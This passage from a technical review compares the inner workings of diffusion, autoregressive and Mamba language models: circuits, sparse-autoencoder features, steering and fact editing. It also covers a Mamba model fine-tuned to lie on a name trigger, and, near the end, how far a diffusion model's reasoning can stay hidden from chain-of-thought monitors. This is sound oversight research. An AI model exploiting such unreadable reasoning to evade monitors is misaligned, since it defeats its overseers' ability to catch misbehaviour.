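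In *Differences in Text Generated by Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues made the kind of controlled comparison this question needs, though they studied the text rather than the circuits. They trained eight versions of a 120-million-parameter transformer, changing the autoregressive objective into the diffusion objective one component at a time by masking the input, counting the loss only on masked tokens, weighting the loss, and letting each prediction use later tokens. All eight models generated text from left to right. Access to later tokens accounted for most of the differences in the text, making neighbouring sentences more similar in meaning and separate texts more varied. The other components had much weaker effects. A circuit analysis of such a series of models would show whether access to later tokens also moves computation to earlier layers.

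### Removing the circuits

Estimated effects may be wrong, so Kong and colleagues also disabled some of the components and connections they had identified. Removing the edges shared by the autoregressive and diffusion models cut accuracy on indirect object identification to 28.1 per cent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4 per cent. The task therefore depends on the shared edges, even though they are a minority of the 1,000.

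For Countdown, Kong and colleagues set selected components in layers 2 to 8 of a diffusion model to zero, and accuracy fell from 91.2 to 35.2 per cent. When they did the same to random or later components, accuracy was 89.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the early components matter for Countdown, but weaker evidence that diffusion training made them matter, because they report no matching test on the autoregressive models, where damaging the early layers might also reduce accuracy severely.

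### The logit lens on single components

Kong and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the outputs of individual attention heads and feed-forward networks. They tracked the results from one token position to the next in the autoregressive models, and across denoising steps at a single position in the diffusion models.

On indirect object identification, several of Qwen's important heads pointed strongly to a person's name, such as "Dan" or "Ben", while Dream's most important components pointed to words like "Browser" and "Kremlin". Names made up a larger share of each component's ten highest-scoring tokens in Dream (13.2 per cent) than in Qwen (7.9 per cent), but in Dream they stood out less from the other tokens. Kong and colleagues infer that autoregressive models rely on a few specialized components, while diffusion models spread the same evidence over many.

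Much of this contrast comes from Qwen. The table gives the average difference between the scores of a component's two highest-scoring tokens, which is large when one token scores far above the rest.

| Task | Qwen | Dream | LLaMA | DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 3.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Semantic infilling | 3.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

LLaMA is autoregressive, but its values are much closer to those of the diffusion models than to Qwen's. The measure also grows with the length of a component's output vector, so a model with larger activations can seem more specialized. Kong and colleagues treat these projections only as a diagnostic, not as proof of what a component predicts.

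### Induction in both directions

Induction heads are a simple mechanism for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without further training. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, looked for induction heads in small autoregressive and masked diffusion transformers trained from scratch. The models had one, two or three attention layers and no feed-forward networks, and the two types differed only in their training objective and attention mask.

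The test text was 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens. A model can predict a token in this text only by finding its other copy. The induction score, measured in nats, is the increase in the log-probability of the correct token compared with a text that doesn't repeat. A score of 1 nat means that the repetition makes the correct token about 2.7 times as probable.

One-layer models scored almost zero. In models with two or three layers, induction appeared suddenly after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps, somewhat earlier in the diffusion models. The two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 nats when the visible copy came first and 4.07 when it came second. An autoregressive model cannot use a copy that comes second, because its causal mask hides later tokens.

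The circuit resembles the standard one but needs an extra step. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie ▢". An autoregressive model predicts the next word at the second "Marie", so its induction head can search for "Marie" directly. A diffusion model predicts at the gap, which contains no word to search for. A first-layer head therefore copies "Marie" from the left into the gap's vector, just as it copies "Marie" into the vector at "Curie". The induction head in the next layer matches the two vectors and copies "Curie" into the gap. For "▢ Curie", another first-layer head does the same with the word on the right.

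Catruna and Radoi tested this account by disabling one head at a time, replacing its output with an average from texts without repetition. Each of the six models they analysed had one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head. In the two-layer models, disabling either head lowered the score by about 2 nats, from between 3.5 and 3.9 nats.

They also tested gaps where the tokens on either side matched different candidates. If the text contains "Marie Curie won" and "Isaac Newton wrote", the gap in "Marie ▢ wrote" matches "Curie" on the left and "Newton" on the right. In the researchers' version, which used random tokens, the models gave the two candidates nearly equal probabilities. Disabling the previous-token head moved the prediction towards the right-hand match, and disabling the next-token head moved it towards the left-hand match, so two separate pathways contribute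 to the answer.

The two-layer diffusion model does better at induction than the autoregressive model because it can use context on both sides of the gap. With four visible tokens on each side, it scored 4.39 nats, compared with 3.46 for the autoregressive model. When the four tokens to the right were hidden, its score fell to 2.23, so bidirectional attention did not make the left-hand pathway stronger.

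A causal mask would break this form of the right-hand pathway, because the earlier "Marie" could not attend to the "Curie" that follows it. This is true even in WeDLM, where gaps can attend to known words on their right. Such a model might still learn to use those words, but it would need a different circuit.

The same small models also represent how much of the text is masked. A linear probe, a simple predictor trained on internal vectors, could recover the masked fraction from the vector at a single position after the first attention layer. Changing that vector along the corresponding direction changed how uncertain the model's predictions were. This fits Ou and colleagues' finding that a diffusion model doesn't need the masking rate as an extra input.

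Evidence from large models is less detailed. Dai and colleagues found retrieval heads in the middle and deeper layers, which would fit a circuit that needs earlier layers to prepare the match. But they identified these heads only by how often the heads gave high attention to the relevant part of the prompt, which can't show whether the heads match neighbouring words as those in the small models do.

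### Sparse autoencoders on masked text

Circuits describe how components connect. To study what the vectors between those components contain, researchers use sparse autoencoders. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Dream and LLaDA, and on Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA 3 8B for comparison. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of six layers in each model, and each autoencoder had about 16,000 features and learned from 150 million tokens.

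In a diffusion model, the activations at a word depend on which other words are masked. Wang and colleagues therefore masked each text at a random rate, ran the model on it once and collected the activations. They trained one set of autoencoders on masked positions, where the model predicts the word, and another on visible positions, where the word is in the input.

Wang and colleagues tested each autoencoder by replacing the model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measuring the change in the model's loss. The loss should rise because a reconstruction discards some information, and it generally did in the autoregressive models. But in early layers of Dream and LLaDA it sometimes fell, particularly when only a few features could be active at once. The reconstruction may remove variation that interferes with later layers, but they did not test why this happens.

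They used a language model to label each feature from the passages that activated it most, then had the language model predict from the label which other passages would activate the feature. One Dream feature responded to the letters "ht", as in "HTS", and the language model used its label to predict every test passage correctly. With another feature's label, for the letter "e", the predictions were right only 29 per cent of the time. So diffusion models have features that people can describe, though the descriptions vary in quality, as they do for autoregressive models.

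Features also survived further training of the diffusion model. Autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained on the tuned version itself, except in layer 27, the deepest. Putting Qwen's autoencoders into Dream in the same way would directly test which features survive the conversion to diffusion.

### Steering while the text takes shape

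Steering adds a feature's direction to the residual stream to push the output towards the corresponding concept. In Dream, Wang and colleagues added it at every position in each of 30 denoising steps. In LLaDA, they added it only at positions that were still masked. They scored the result as

$$S=C+0.3\,P,$$

where $C$ is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the concept and $P$ is the relative fall in perplexity, which is negative if the text becomes less fluent. The table compares Qwen with Dream, using autoencoders with 80 active features.

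| Layer | Qwen | Dream, trained on visible positions | Dream, trained on masked positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Dream had the best score in five of the six layers, by a wide margin in the deepest. In the first three of these layers, though, its lead came almost entirely from fluency, as steering increased the concept by 0.16 to 0.18 in Qwen and by 0.13 to 0.19 in Dream. Dream's features clearly changed the concept more than Qwen's only in layers 23 and 27.

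The interventions also differ in total size. Wang and colleagues tried the same range of strengths on both kinds of model, but Dream recomputes every position 30 times, with the intervention applied each time, whereas Qwen computes each generated token once. Some of Dream's advantage could come from this repetition rather than from better features.

Wang and colleagues also used the same autoencoders to track how Dream's features change during generation. On 800 school mathematics problems, with one token filled in per step, Dream answered 8 per cent correctly when it filled positions in a random order, and 56 or 59 per cent with two rules based on confidence. With the confidence rules, the features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled. Features in the deep layers kept changing even after the program had fixed a token, which a causal mask would prevent. Wang and colleagues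 suggest that these changes could help researchers design better filling orders, but so far they have shown only that the changes accompany higher accuracy.

### Features form at different times

Steering with equal strength at every step is wasteful if a text's topic or tone forms in only a few of them. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on LLaDA, Dream and two 124-million-parameter diffusion models, SEDD and Sahoo and colleagues' MDLM. They used a version of the logit lens adapted to diffusion to help choose the layers. They selected features that distinguish, for example, sports from business news or positive from negative film reviews, and tracked them through generation.

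In MDLM, topic features reached half of their final change after 2 per cent of the denoising steps, and sentiment features after 23 per cent. In LLaDA, by contrast, about 72 per cent of the change in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the steps, while topic and style features changed more gradually. In Dream, all the measured change came in the last quarter of the steps. Zhou and colleagues attribute this delay to Dream's autoregressive starting weights, but Dream and LLaDA differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm it.

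A simplified calculation shows why the timing of steering matters. Let $\alpha_t$ be the strength of steering at step $t$, $s_t$ its effect on the attribute per unit of strength, and $c_t$ a coefficient for the damage it does to the text. Minimizing the total damage, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_t c_t\alpha_t^2$, for a required total effect, $\sum_t\alpha_ts_t$, gives strengths proportional to $s_t/c_t$, so steering should be strongest at the steps where its effect is largest relative to the damage coefficient.

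Suppose two steps have equal damage coefficients, $c_t=1$, and effects of 3 and 1 per unit of strength. A strength of 1 at both steps gives a total effect of 4 and overall damage of 1. Strengths of 1.2 and 0.4 give the same effect with damage of 0.8. If both steps had the same effect, using unequal strengths would not reduce the damage.

Since nobody can measure $s_t$ and $c_t$ directly, Zhou and colleagues set the steering strength for each part of the process in proportion to how much the relevant features normally grow there. Across seven steering tasks, this gave a better balance between control and text quality than constant steering. Wang and colleagues used a constant schedule, so their results may understate how well steering can work in diffusion models.

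Zhou and colleagues also compared features between models and concluded that the training objective shapes features more than the architecture does. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training data but different losses, and their features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. MDLM and Dream share a type of loss but differ greatly in size and architecture, and their similarity was 0.23. Both values are low, and only the first pair isolates the effect of the loss. All four models they compared are diffusion models, so the result doesn't show how closely Dream's features match those it inherited from Qwen.

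## Circuits and facts in models that replace attention with recurrence

Mamba generates text from left to right, as GPT-2 does, but it moves information between positions with a recurrence instead of attention heads. If a finding about transformers also holds in Mamba, it can't depend on softmax attention. Mamba continues repeated patterns, copies names and recalls facts in ways that resemble a transformer's, but it uses different components. It is worse than transformers at retrieving exact details from the prompt, and hybrid models rely on their few attention layers for much of this retrieval.

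Most of the experiments date from 2024 and used versions of the original Mamba with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Newer recurrent layers, such as the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5, update their state by a different rule, so the results may not apply to them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

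### Inside a Mamba layer

The original Mamba has a single kind of layer, which replaces both attention and the feed-forward network. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, break it down into a few steps. If $r_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, the layer computes

$$a_i=W_ar_i,\qquad c_i=\text{SiLU}(\text{Conv}(a_{i-3},\dots,a_i)),\qquad s_i=\text{SSM}(c_1,\dots,c_i),$$

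$$g_i=\text{SiLU}(W_gr_i),\qquad o_i=W_o(s_i\circ g_i).$$

Conv is a convolution, which takes a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. SSM is the state-space recurrence. The vector $g_i$ is a gate that multiplies the recurrence's output entry by entry. The layer adds the result, $o_i$, to the residual stream.

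Information can therefore pass between positions through the convolution, which reaches back only three tokens, or through the state, which can carry it over any distance.

### Induction without an attention head

If a text contains "Marie Curie won" and later "Marie" again, a transformer needs two attention heads in different layers to predict "Curie". Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found that a Mamba model with 130 million parameters does most of this within one layer, the seventeenth:

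1. At "won", the convolution combines the vectors of "Marie", "Curie" and "won".
2. The recurrence writes this combination into the state.
3. The state carries it forward to the second "Marie".
4. At the second "Marie", the layer reads "Curie" out of the state.

The state can store values under keys here, as it does in linear attention. The convolution makes this possible by bringing the first name and surname together at one position, so that "Marie" can supply the key and "Curie" the value.

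To find the circuit, the researchers ran the model on a second text that replaced the first "Curie" with a different word. They copied the state just before the second "Marie" from this run into the original one, one layer at a time. Copying layer 17's state lowered the score of "Curie" the most, layer 20's had a weaker effect, and the other layers' had almost none. They then patched the separate inputs to layer 17's state, and only the input at the position after "Curie" mattered much. The convolution in that input drew on both "Marie" and "Curie". These tests establish which layer and positions matter, but the key-value description is an interpretation.

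The convolution thus does the job of the transformer's previous-token head. The convolution could already combine the two names at "Curie", but Mamba combines them one token later. Wang and colleagues call this delay the "off-by-one motif" and don't know why it occurs.

### What a patch to the state replaces

In a transformer, a researcher can patch the key and value at one position without changing those at other positions. A recurrent state mixes everything the layer has processed so far, so patching it replaces information from many tokens at once.

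Take the one-number recurrence that halves its state at each step and adds the next input. The inputs 4, 2 and 1 give the states 4, 4 and 3. In a corrupted run with inputs 0, 6 and 1, the states are 0, 6 and 4. Different patches to the corrupted run give different results:

| Patch from the original run | States | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 6, 4 | 4 |
| The second state | 0, 4, 3 | 3 |
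| Only the first input | 4, 8, 5 | 5 |
| Only the second input | 0, 2, 2 | 2 |

Patching the second state restores the original result, but it doesn't show that the two inputs push the final state in opposite directions. To separate their effects, the researcher has to patch what each token adds to the state.

A researcher may also want to stop a layer from moving any information between tokens. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does this by replacing the convolution's inputs at every position with those from a corrupted prompt. The recurrence comes after the convolution, so it too receives only corrupted information. This method blocks only the information that differs between the two prompts.

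### A circuit for copying names

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used these interventions to study indirect object identification in a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters. Their prompts named three people in the first sentence and repeated two of the names in the second. For example, after a sentence about Isaac, Lucas and Lauren going to the office, the model should continue "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to" with "Lucas". The model solved about 96 per cent of the prompts.

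GPT-2 small solves the two-name version with several groups of attention heads. "Name mover" heads at the final word attend to the earlier names and copy the right one (*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, 2025). "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong name, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

In Mamba, layer 39 moves much of the task information between tokens. Researchers blocked this movement in every layer, then unblocked whichever layer helped most, one at a time, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. They did this for each combination of prompt template and corruption. Layers 15 and 39 were in every resulting set of unblocked layers, while layer 0 was in only 18 per cent of the sets.

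Each name entered layer 39's state one position late, as in the induction circuit. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have shifted the names. The researchers patched the convolution's contribution from each relative position separately and found that the contribution from the preceding token was the one that mattered. This suggests that layer 39's convolution shifted the names.

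They also tested how the layer represents names. For each name and position, they averaged 50 to 100 of the vectors entering the recurrence. In new prompts, they subtracted the current name's average and added another name's. The model then preferred the substituted name more than 95 per cent of the time. A name therefore behaves much like a direction that researchers can add or remove.

The averages were interchangeable among the three names in the first sentence, but much less so between the first sentence and the second. Some layer before 39 must therefore treat the repeated names differently. Layer 39's convolution can't do so, because it reaches back only two tokens in this model. (Its weights for the third are always zero, which the researchers attribute to a probable bug in the training code.)

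Layer 39 sends the useful result almost entirely to the final word. In a reduced version of the network that still solved 85.2 per cent of the prompts, removing the layer's connections from all other positions lowered accuracy only to 83.8 per cent. The layer plays a similar role to the name mover heads, but the circuit is incomplete. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not determine what information earlier layers exchange between tokens or how later layers turn the result into a prediction.

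### Where Mamba recalls facts

Sharma and colleagues applied causal tracing to Mamba-2.8b and to Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They replaced the subject of each prompt with another subject instead of adding noise to it. For example, they replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé in "Michael Jordan professionally played", which changed the answer from basketball to soccer. They then restored vectors from the original run, one position and layer at a time, and averaged the effects over 400 facts.

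Both models had strong effects at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. The components responsible did not match so neatly:

| | Pythia-2.8b | Mamba-2.8b |
|---|---|---|
| Effect mainly at the end of the subject | Feed-forward networks | Only the gate, and weakly |
| Effect mainly at the end of the prompt | Attention | Convolution and recurrence |
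| Strong effect at both | Residual stream | Residual stream and the layer's output |

The convolution and recurrence in Mamba matter at similar points to attention in a transformer. But no part of a Mamba layer fully corresponds to the feed-forward networks, where researchers usually think a transformer looks up facts.

### Editing a fact

ROME, the editing method from Kevin Meng and colleagues, treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The key $k$ represents the subject, such as "Emmanuel Macron". To make the model answer "England" instead of "France" to "Emmanuel Macron is the President of", the method first finds a value $v$ that produces the new answer. The simplest change to the matrix that stores $v$ under $k$ is

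$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The edit applies the delta rule's correction once, to the weights instead of a recurrent state. ROME's version is also designed to leave unrelated facts unchanged.

In a transformer, ROME edits the matrix that projects the feed-forward network's hidden activations down to the size of the residual stream. Mamba has no such network, so Sharma and colleagues tried ROME on each of the layer's three large matrices, $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$, using 2,000 facts. They checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original, including when they rephrased the prompt, and whether its answers about similar subjects stayed the same.

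Editing $W_a$, $W_g$ or $W_o$ worked well across a range of early and middle layers, and $W_o$ gave the best results overall. Edits to $W_a$ in early layers often failed when the wording changed. Edits to $W_g$ failed abruptly in some middle layers, although causal tracing alone might have suggested editing it, since the gate's effect is concentrated at the end of the subject. Tracing was therefore an imperfect guide to where best to edit, as Peter Hase and colleagues had already found in transformers.

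Sharma and colleagues also tried to replace the model's computation of a relation with a linear formula estimated from five examples. For "plays the sport", the formula turns the vector for an athlete directly into a prediction of the sport. It retrieved more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and for 11 in Pythia. It did poorly in both models when a relation had many possible answers.

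They suggest that left-to-right processing itself makes models recall facts at the end of the subject, because the model hasn't read the whole name until then. This fits Mamba and Pythia, which both process text left to right but use different sequence mixers. It can't be the full explanation, since Park and Jo found an effect at the same token in LLaDA, which has bidirectional attention.

### Attention maps without attention

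A Mamba layer has no attention weights, but its recurrence can be written as a matrix $M$. Each entry combines how an earlier token updates the state, how much of that update remains at a later token, and how the later token reads the state. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024), Ameen Ali, Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf extracted these matrices and plotted them as attention maps.

The matrices from a 130-million-parameter Mamba looked similar to the attention maps of Pythia-160M, and in both models the deeper layers connected more distant tokens. But Mamba's entries, unlike attention weights, can be negative and have no fixed total, and there are several other reasons why matrices that look similar can have different meanings.

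One difficulty is the number of maps. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025), which applies Mamba to biology, notes that a single Mamba layer produces far more maps than an attention layer because each channel has its own. A layer in the 130-million-parameter model has 1,536 channels. Averaging the maps can hide strong connections, since weights of 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another average to zero.

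Each entry also depends on the tokens in between, because they determine how much of the old state remains. In softmax attention, other tokens affect a weight only through the denominator.

The column labels can also be misleading, because the matrix describes the recurrence, which receives vectors that the convolution has already mixed. In the induction example, the map would show the second "Marie" drawing on "won", although the information it retrieves is "Curie".

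This mixing also makes a standard experiment unreliable. In a transformer, researchers can block the path from one token to another by setting a single attention score to minus infinity. Sharma and colleagues tried the equivalent in Mamba by subtracting one position's contribution from a later position's output. The model could often still use the token when copying text or recalling facts, because the convolution had also spread the token's information to the next three positions. Those contributions can't be subtracted in the same way, because they pass through the SiLU function, which is nonlinear, so its output can't be split into a sum of contributions from each token.

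They settled for a blunter intervention, replacing a token's input to the convolution with an average vector in ten neighbouring layers at a time. This stopped the token from passing information to any later position through those layers. Across 700 facts, blocking the words outside the subject in early and middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to half. Blocking the subject did the most damage in the early layers, where Mamba combines the parts of the name, and again around layers 43 to 48, where it appears to pass the fact to later positions. This sequence resembles what Mor Geva and colleagues found in GPT models. But the intervention affects all later positions, so it can't show that the information goes directly to the final one.

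### Features and lenses

Wang and colleagues also compared the contents of the residual stream. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M and the 130-million-parameter Mamba, two models trained on the same text collection. For every Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens.

| Comparison with Pythia's features | Mean correlation of the best matches |
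|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained again with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| A second autoencoder on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Replacing the architecture therefore changed the features barely more than retraining the same architecture did. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its match near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. A comparison with RWKV supported the same conclusion. But individual neurons showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

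The highest correlations mostly came from simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. Any competent model is likely to represent these, so they reveal little about how it computes. More complex features often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, sometimes because two features shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it. A high correlation shows that two features respond to the same text, but not that they have the same effect on the output.

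Methods that read predictions from the residual stream need little adaptation for Mamba and RWKV, which also have one. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested the logit lens and the "tuned lens", which corrects each layer's vector with a learned linear transformation before reading a prediction from it. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers.

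The logit lens did much worse on Mamba's early layers than on RWKV's because these Mamba models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, so the lens returns the input token in those layers. A transformer that shares its matrices could do the same, so this difference doesn't come from the recurrence.

Paulo and colleagues also fine-tuned Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Linear probes trained only on "Alice" prompts, which the model answered truthfully, could still find the correct answer in its activations on "Bob" prompts. They got similar results with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text as this Mamba.

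### Steering through the state

The state of a recurrent model gives researchers an additional place to intervene. To steer a transformer, researchers often average its residual-stream activations over examples that show a behaviour, do the same for examples that don't, and add the difference between the two averages to the activations as the model generates text. Paulo and colleagues did this for seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, and then made the same calculation with the recurrent state.

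Steering through the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM-3b. For some behaviours, it had almost no effect in either model. RWKV-v5 responded less strongly than Llama 2, but more consistently as the researchers increased the steering strength. The results did not support their expectation that recurrent models would be easier to steer.

Steering through the state also worked in Mamba and RWKV. Combining it with steering through the residual stream usually helped slightly, but by less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the residual stream already changes the state. More practically, the state lasts, so a vector can be added once, whereas ordinary steering adds it at every token. The researchers added a "Use French" vector to RWKV's state once, just before its answer to "Tell me a story about dogs", and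 it wrote the story in French. This one example doesn't show how reliably a single change lasts through a long answer.

### Recall from a fixed-size state

Mamba resembles transformers least on tasks that require exact details from the prompt. Any fixed-size state limits how much arbitrary text a model can copy. A state of 1,000 bits has $2^{1000}$ possible values, and each random token from a vocabulary of 1,024 takes 10 bits to specify. The state therefore can't distinguish all possible texts longer than 100 tokens, so the model can't copy all of them correctly. A transformer avoids this limit because its cache grows with the text. Overlapping keys can also cause errors well before a recurrent state is full.

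Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) summarize the earlier evidence in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. Samy Jelassi and colleagues showed in theory and in experiments that state-space models have difficulty copying precisely. Simran Arora and colleagues attributed most of the performance gap between attention and a related family of convolutional models to associative recall, the ability to return the item paired with a given key.

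Recurrent models also tend to do poorly on MMLU for their level of knowledge, unless their developers train them for much longer. MMLU asks a question, lists four answers and requires the letter of the correct one. A model therefore has to know the answer and also find the letter beside it. Bick and colleagues separated these abilities in Llama-3.1-8B by removing its final layers, which damaged its knowledge but left its MMLU score almost intact. In the last two remaining layers, they then kept at most two attention heads:

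| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Average on knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Head 22 in layer 16 and head 24 in layer 17 | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Only head 24 in layer 17 | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Only head 22 in layer 16 | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the shortened model needs both heads. Head 22 is a "gather" head, which collects the information in each answer line at the line break that ends it. Head 24 is an "aggregate" head, which compares the four line breaks at the end of the prompt's processing and gives the most weight to the correct answer's.

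Llama relies somewhat less on these heads when all its layers are present. When tested on looking up one of 20 words in a list of word-number pairs, the full model was right 85.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 76 per cent without the gather head and to 62 per cent without the aggregate head.

### Gathering and aggregating without attention

Bick and colleagues found the same two-stage method in the recurrent models Falcon-Mamba-7B, which is built on the original Mamba, and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on MMLU held up when they restricted the important channels or heads to the connections needed for gathering and aggregating.

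Falcon-Mamba is better evidence than Llamba that the two architectures learn this method independently. Llamba's important heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as Llama's, but Llamba could have acquired them by imitating Llama.

The recurrent models carry out the method less precisely. Their maps are smoother, so gathering picks up words from neighbouring answers, and aggregating spreads weight to tokens near the correct line break. They also need more components. In the shortened models, Llama reached 98 per cent of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, Llamba reached 95 per cent of its score with two heads, and Falcon-Mamba reached 86 per cent of its score with four channels.

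In another 2025 study, Aryaman Arora and colleagues concluded instead that the architectures use different mechanisms, with transformers retrieving information by associating keys with values and state-space models retrieving it directly. They trained models with at most three layers on artificial tasks, and Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference in scale. The induction circuit in the 24-layer Mamba appears to store a key with a value, which also suggests that such small models may not be representative.

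### What attention restores in hybrids

Dao and Gu suspected that the attention layers in a hybrid look up particular earlier tokens. Bick and colleagues tested this in Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. They chose nine attention heads that seemed important for MMLU and stopped them from collecting information at the end of the prompt. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while the average on knowledge tests stayed at about 70 per cent. The intact Mamba-2 layers could not make up for the loss.

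This shows that Zamba2 had learned to leave aggregation to attention. To see whether attention could repair a recurrent model, the researchers built another version of Llamba by training each Mamba-2 layer separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama. This version scored 64 per cent on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 per cent on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67. They then put Llama's original layers back, one at a time and without further training:

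| Change to the recurrent model | MMLU |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Restore only head 24 in layer 17 | 44% |
| Restore heads 24 and 27 in layer 17 | 50% |
| Restore all of layer 17 | 50% |

Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score. Two attention heads recovered half of the gap to Llama. Bick and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from a few heads rather than the whole model, but the other half remains unexplained. Some of it may come from the model's slightly weaker knowledge, or from retrieval that depends on several layers together, which can't be detected by replacing one layer at a time.

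The researchers located the important heads in three models and found them near the middle each time, so they suggest placing a hybrid model's attention layers there.

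## Reading a model's reasoning when it revises text over many steps

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, is easier to study than a network's internal vectors because people can read it. Developers have other models monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. In a model that writes from left to right, the text also shows the order in which the model did the work.

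A diffusion model can rewrite its draft many times before anyone sees the result. DiffusionGemma is a good test case because researchers can compare it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model it started from. Any difference in how readable their reasoning is must come mainly from the generation method, the bidirectional attention that goes with it, or the extra training.

### What one denoising step passes to the next

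DiffusionGemma starts each block of text as 256 random tokens, which its developers call a "canvas". At each denoising step, the network predicts token probabilities for every position, and the sampler uses them to draw a candidate token for each one. The sampler keeps the candidates where the network is most certain and puts new random tokens everywhere else.

The sampler decides how many positions to accept using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability. It accepts positions in order of increasing entropy and stops once their total entropy exceeds 0.1. If four positions have entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.40, it accepts the first three and then stops, because their total is 0.13. The sampler repeats this selection from scratch at every step.

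The process runs for at most 48 steps. It ends sooner if the average entropy falls to 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous step. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, it takes about 12 steps on average.

LLaDA passes only words and mask tokens from one step to the next, but DiffusionGemma also passes a "self-conditioning" vector for each position. Engels and colleagues give the formula as

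$$S^t=\text{softmax}(\ell^t/\tau_t)\,W_E,$$

where $\ell^t$ contains the logits at step $t$ and $W_E$ is the table of token embeddings. The temperature $\tau_t$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during the process, which makes the probabilities increasingly sharp. Each vector is an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If "rain" has probability 0.6 and embedding (1, 0), and "snow" has probability 0.4 and embedding (0, 1), the vector is (0.6, 0.4). A small feed-forward module transforms it, and the network adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas.

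The canvas holds only one token per position, but the vector can represent several alternatives at once. It does so even where the sampler has just put a random token on the canvas. Someone who reads only the canvas would miss these alternatives.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much reasoning a model could do without writing anything readable. The method breaks the model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs, such as additions and multiplications. The computation's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can run at once, then two, then one.

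The researcher then marks the states that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through any of them. In an autoregressive transformer, every written token counts as readable, so the longest opaque path is one pass through the network. Its depth is at most proportional to

$$L(\log T+\log D),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens and $D$ the number of entries in each vector. A problem that requires a longer chain of dependent steps forces the model to write down some of its intermediate results. This is a major reason to expect a chain of thought to be informative on hard problems.

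Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally impractical, so published figures are upper bounds. Engels and colleagues calculated them for a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
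| DiffusionGemma, if they are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

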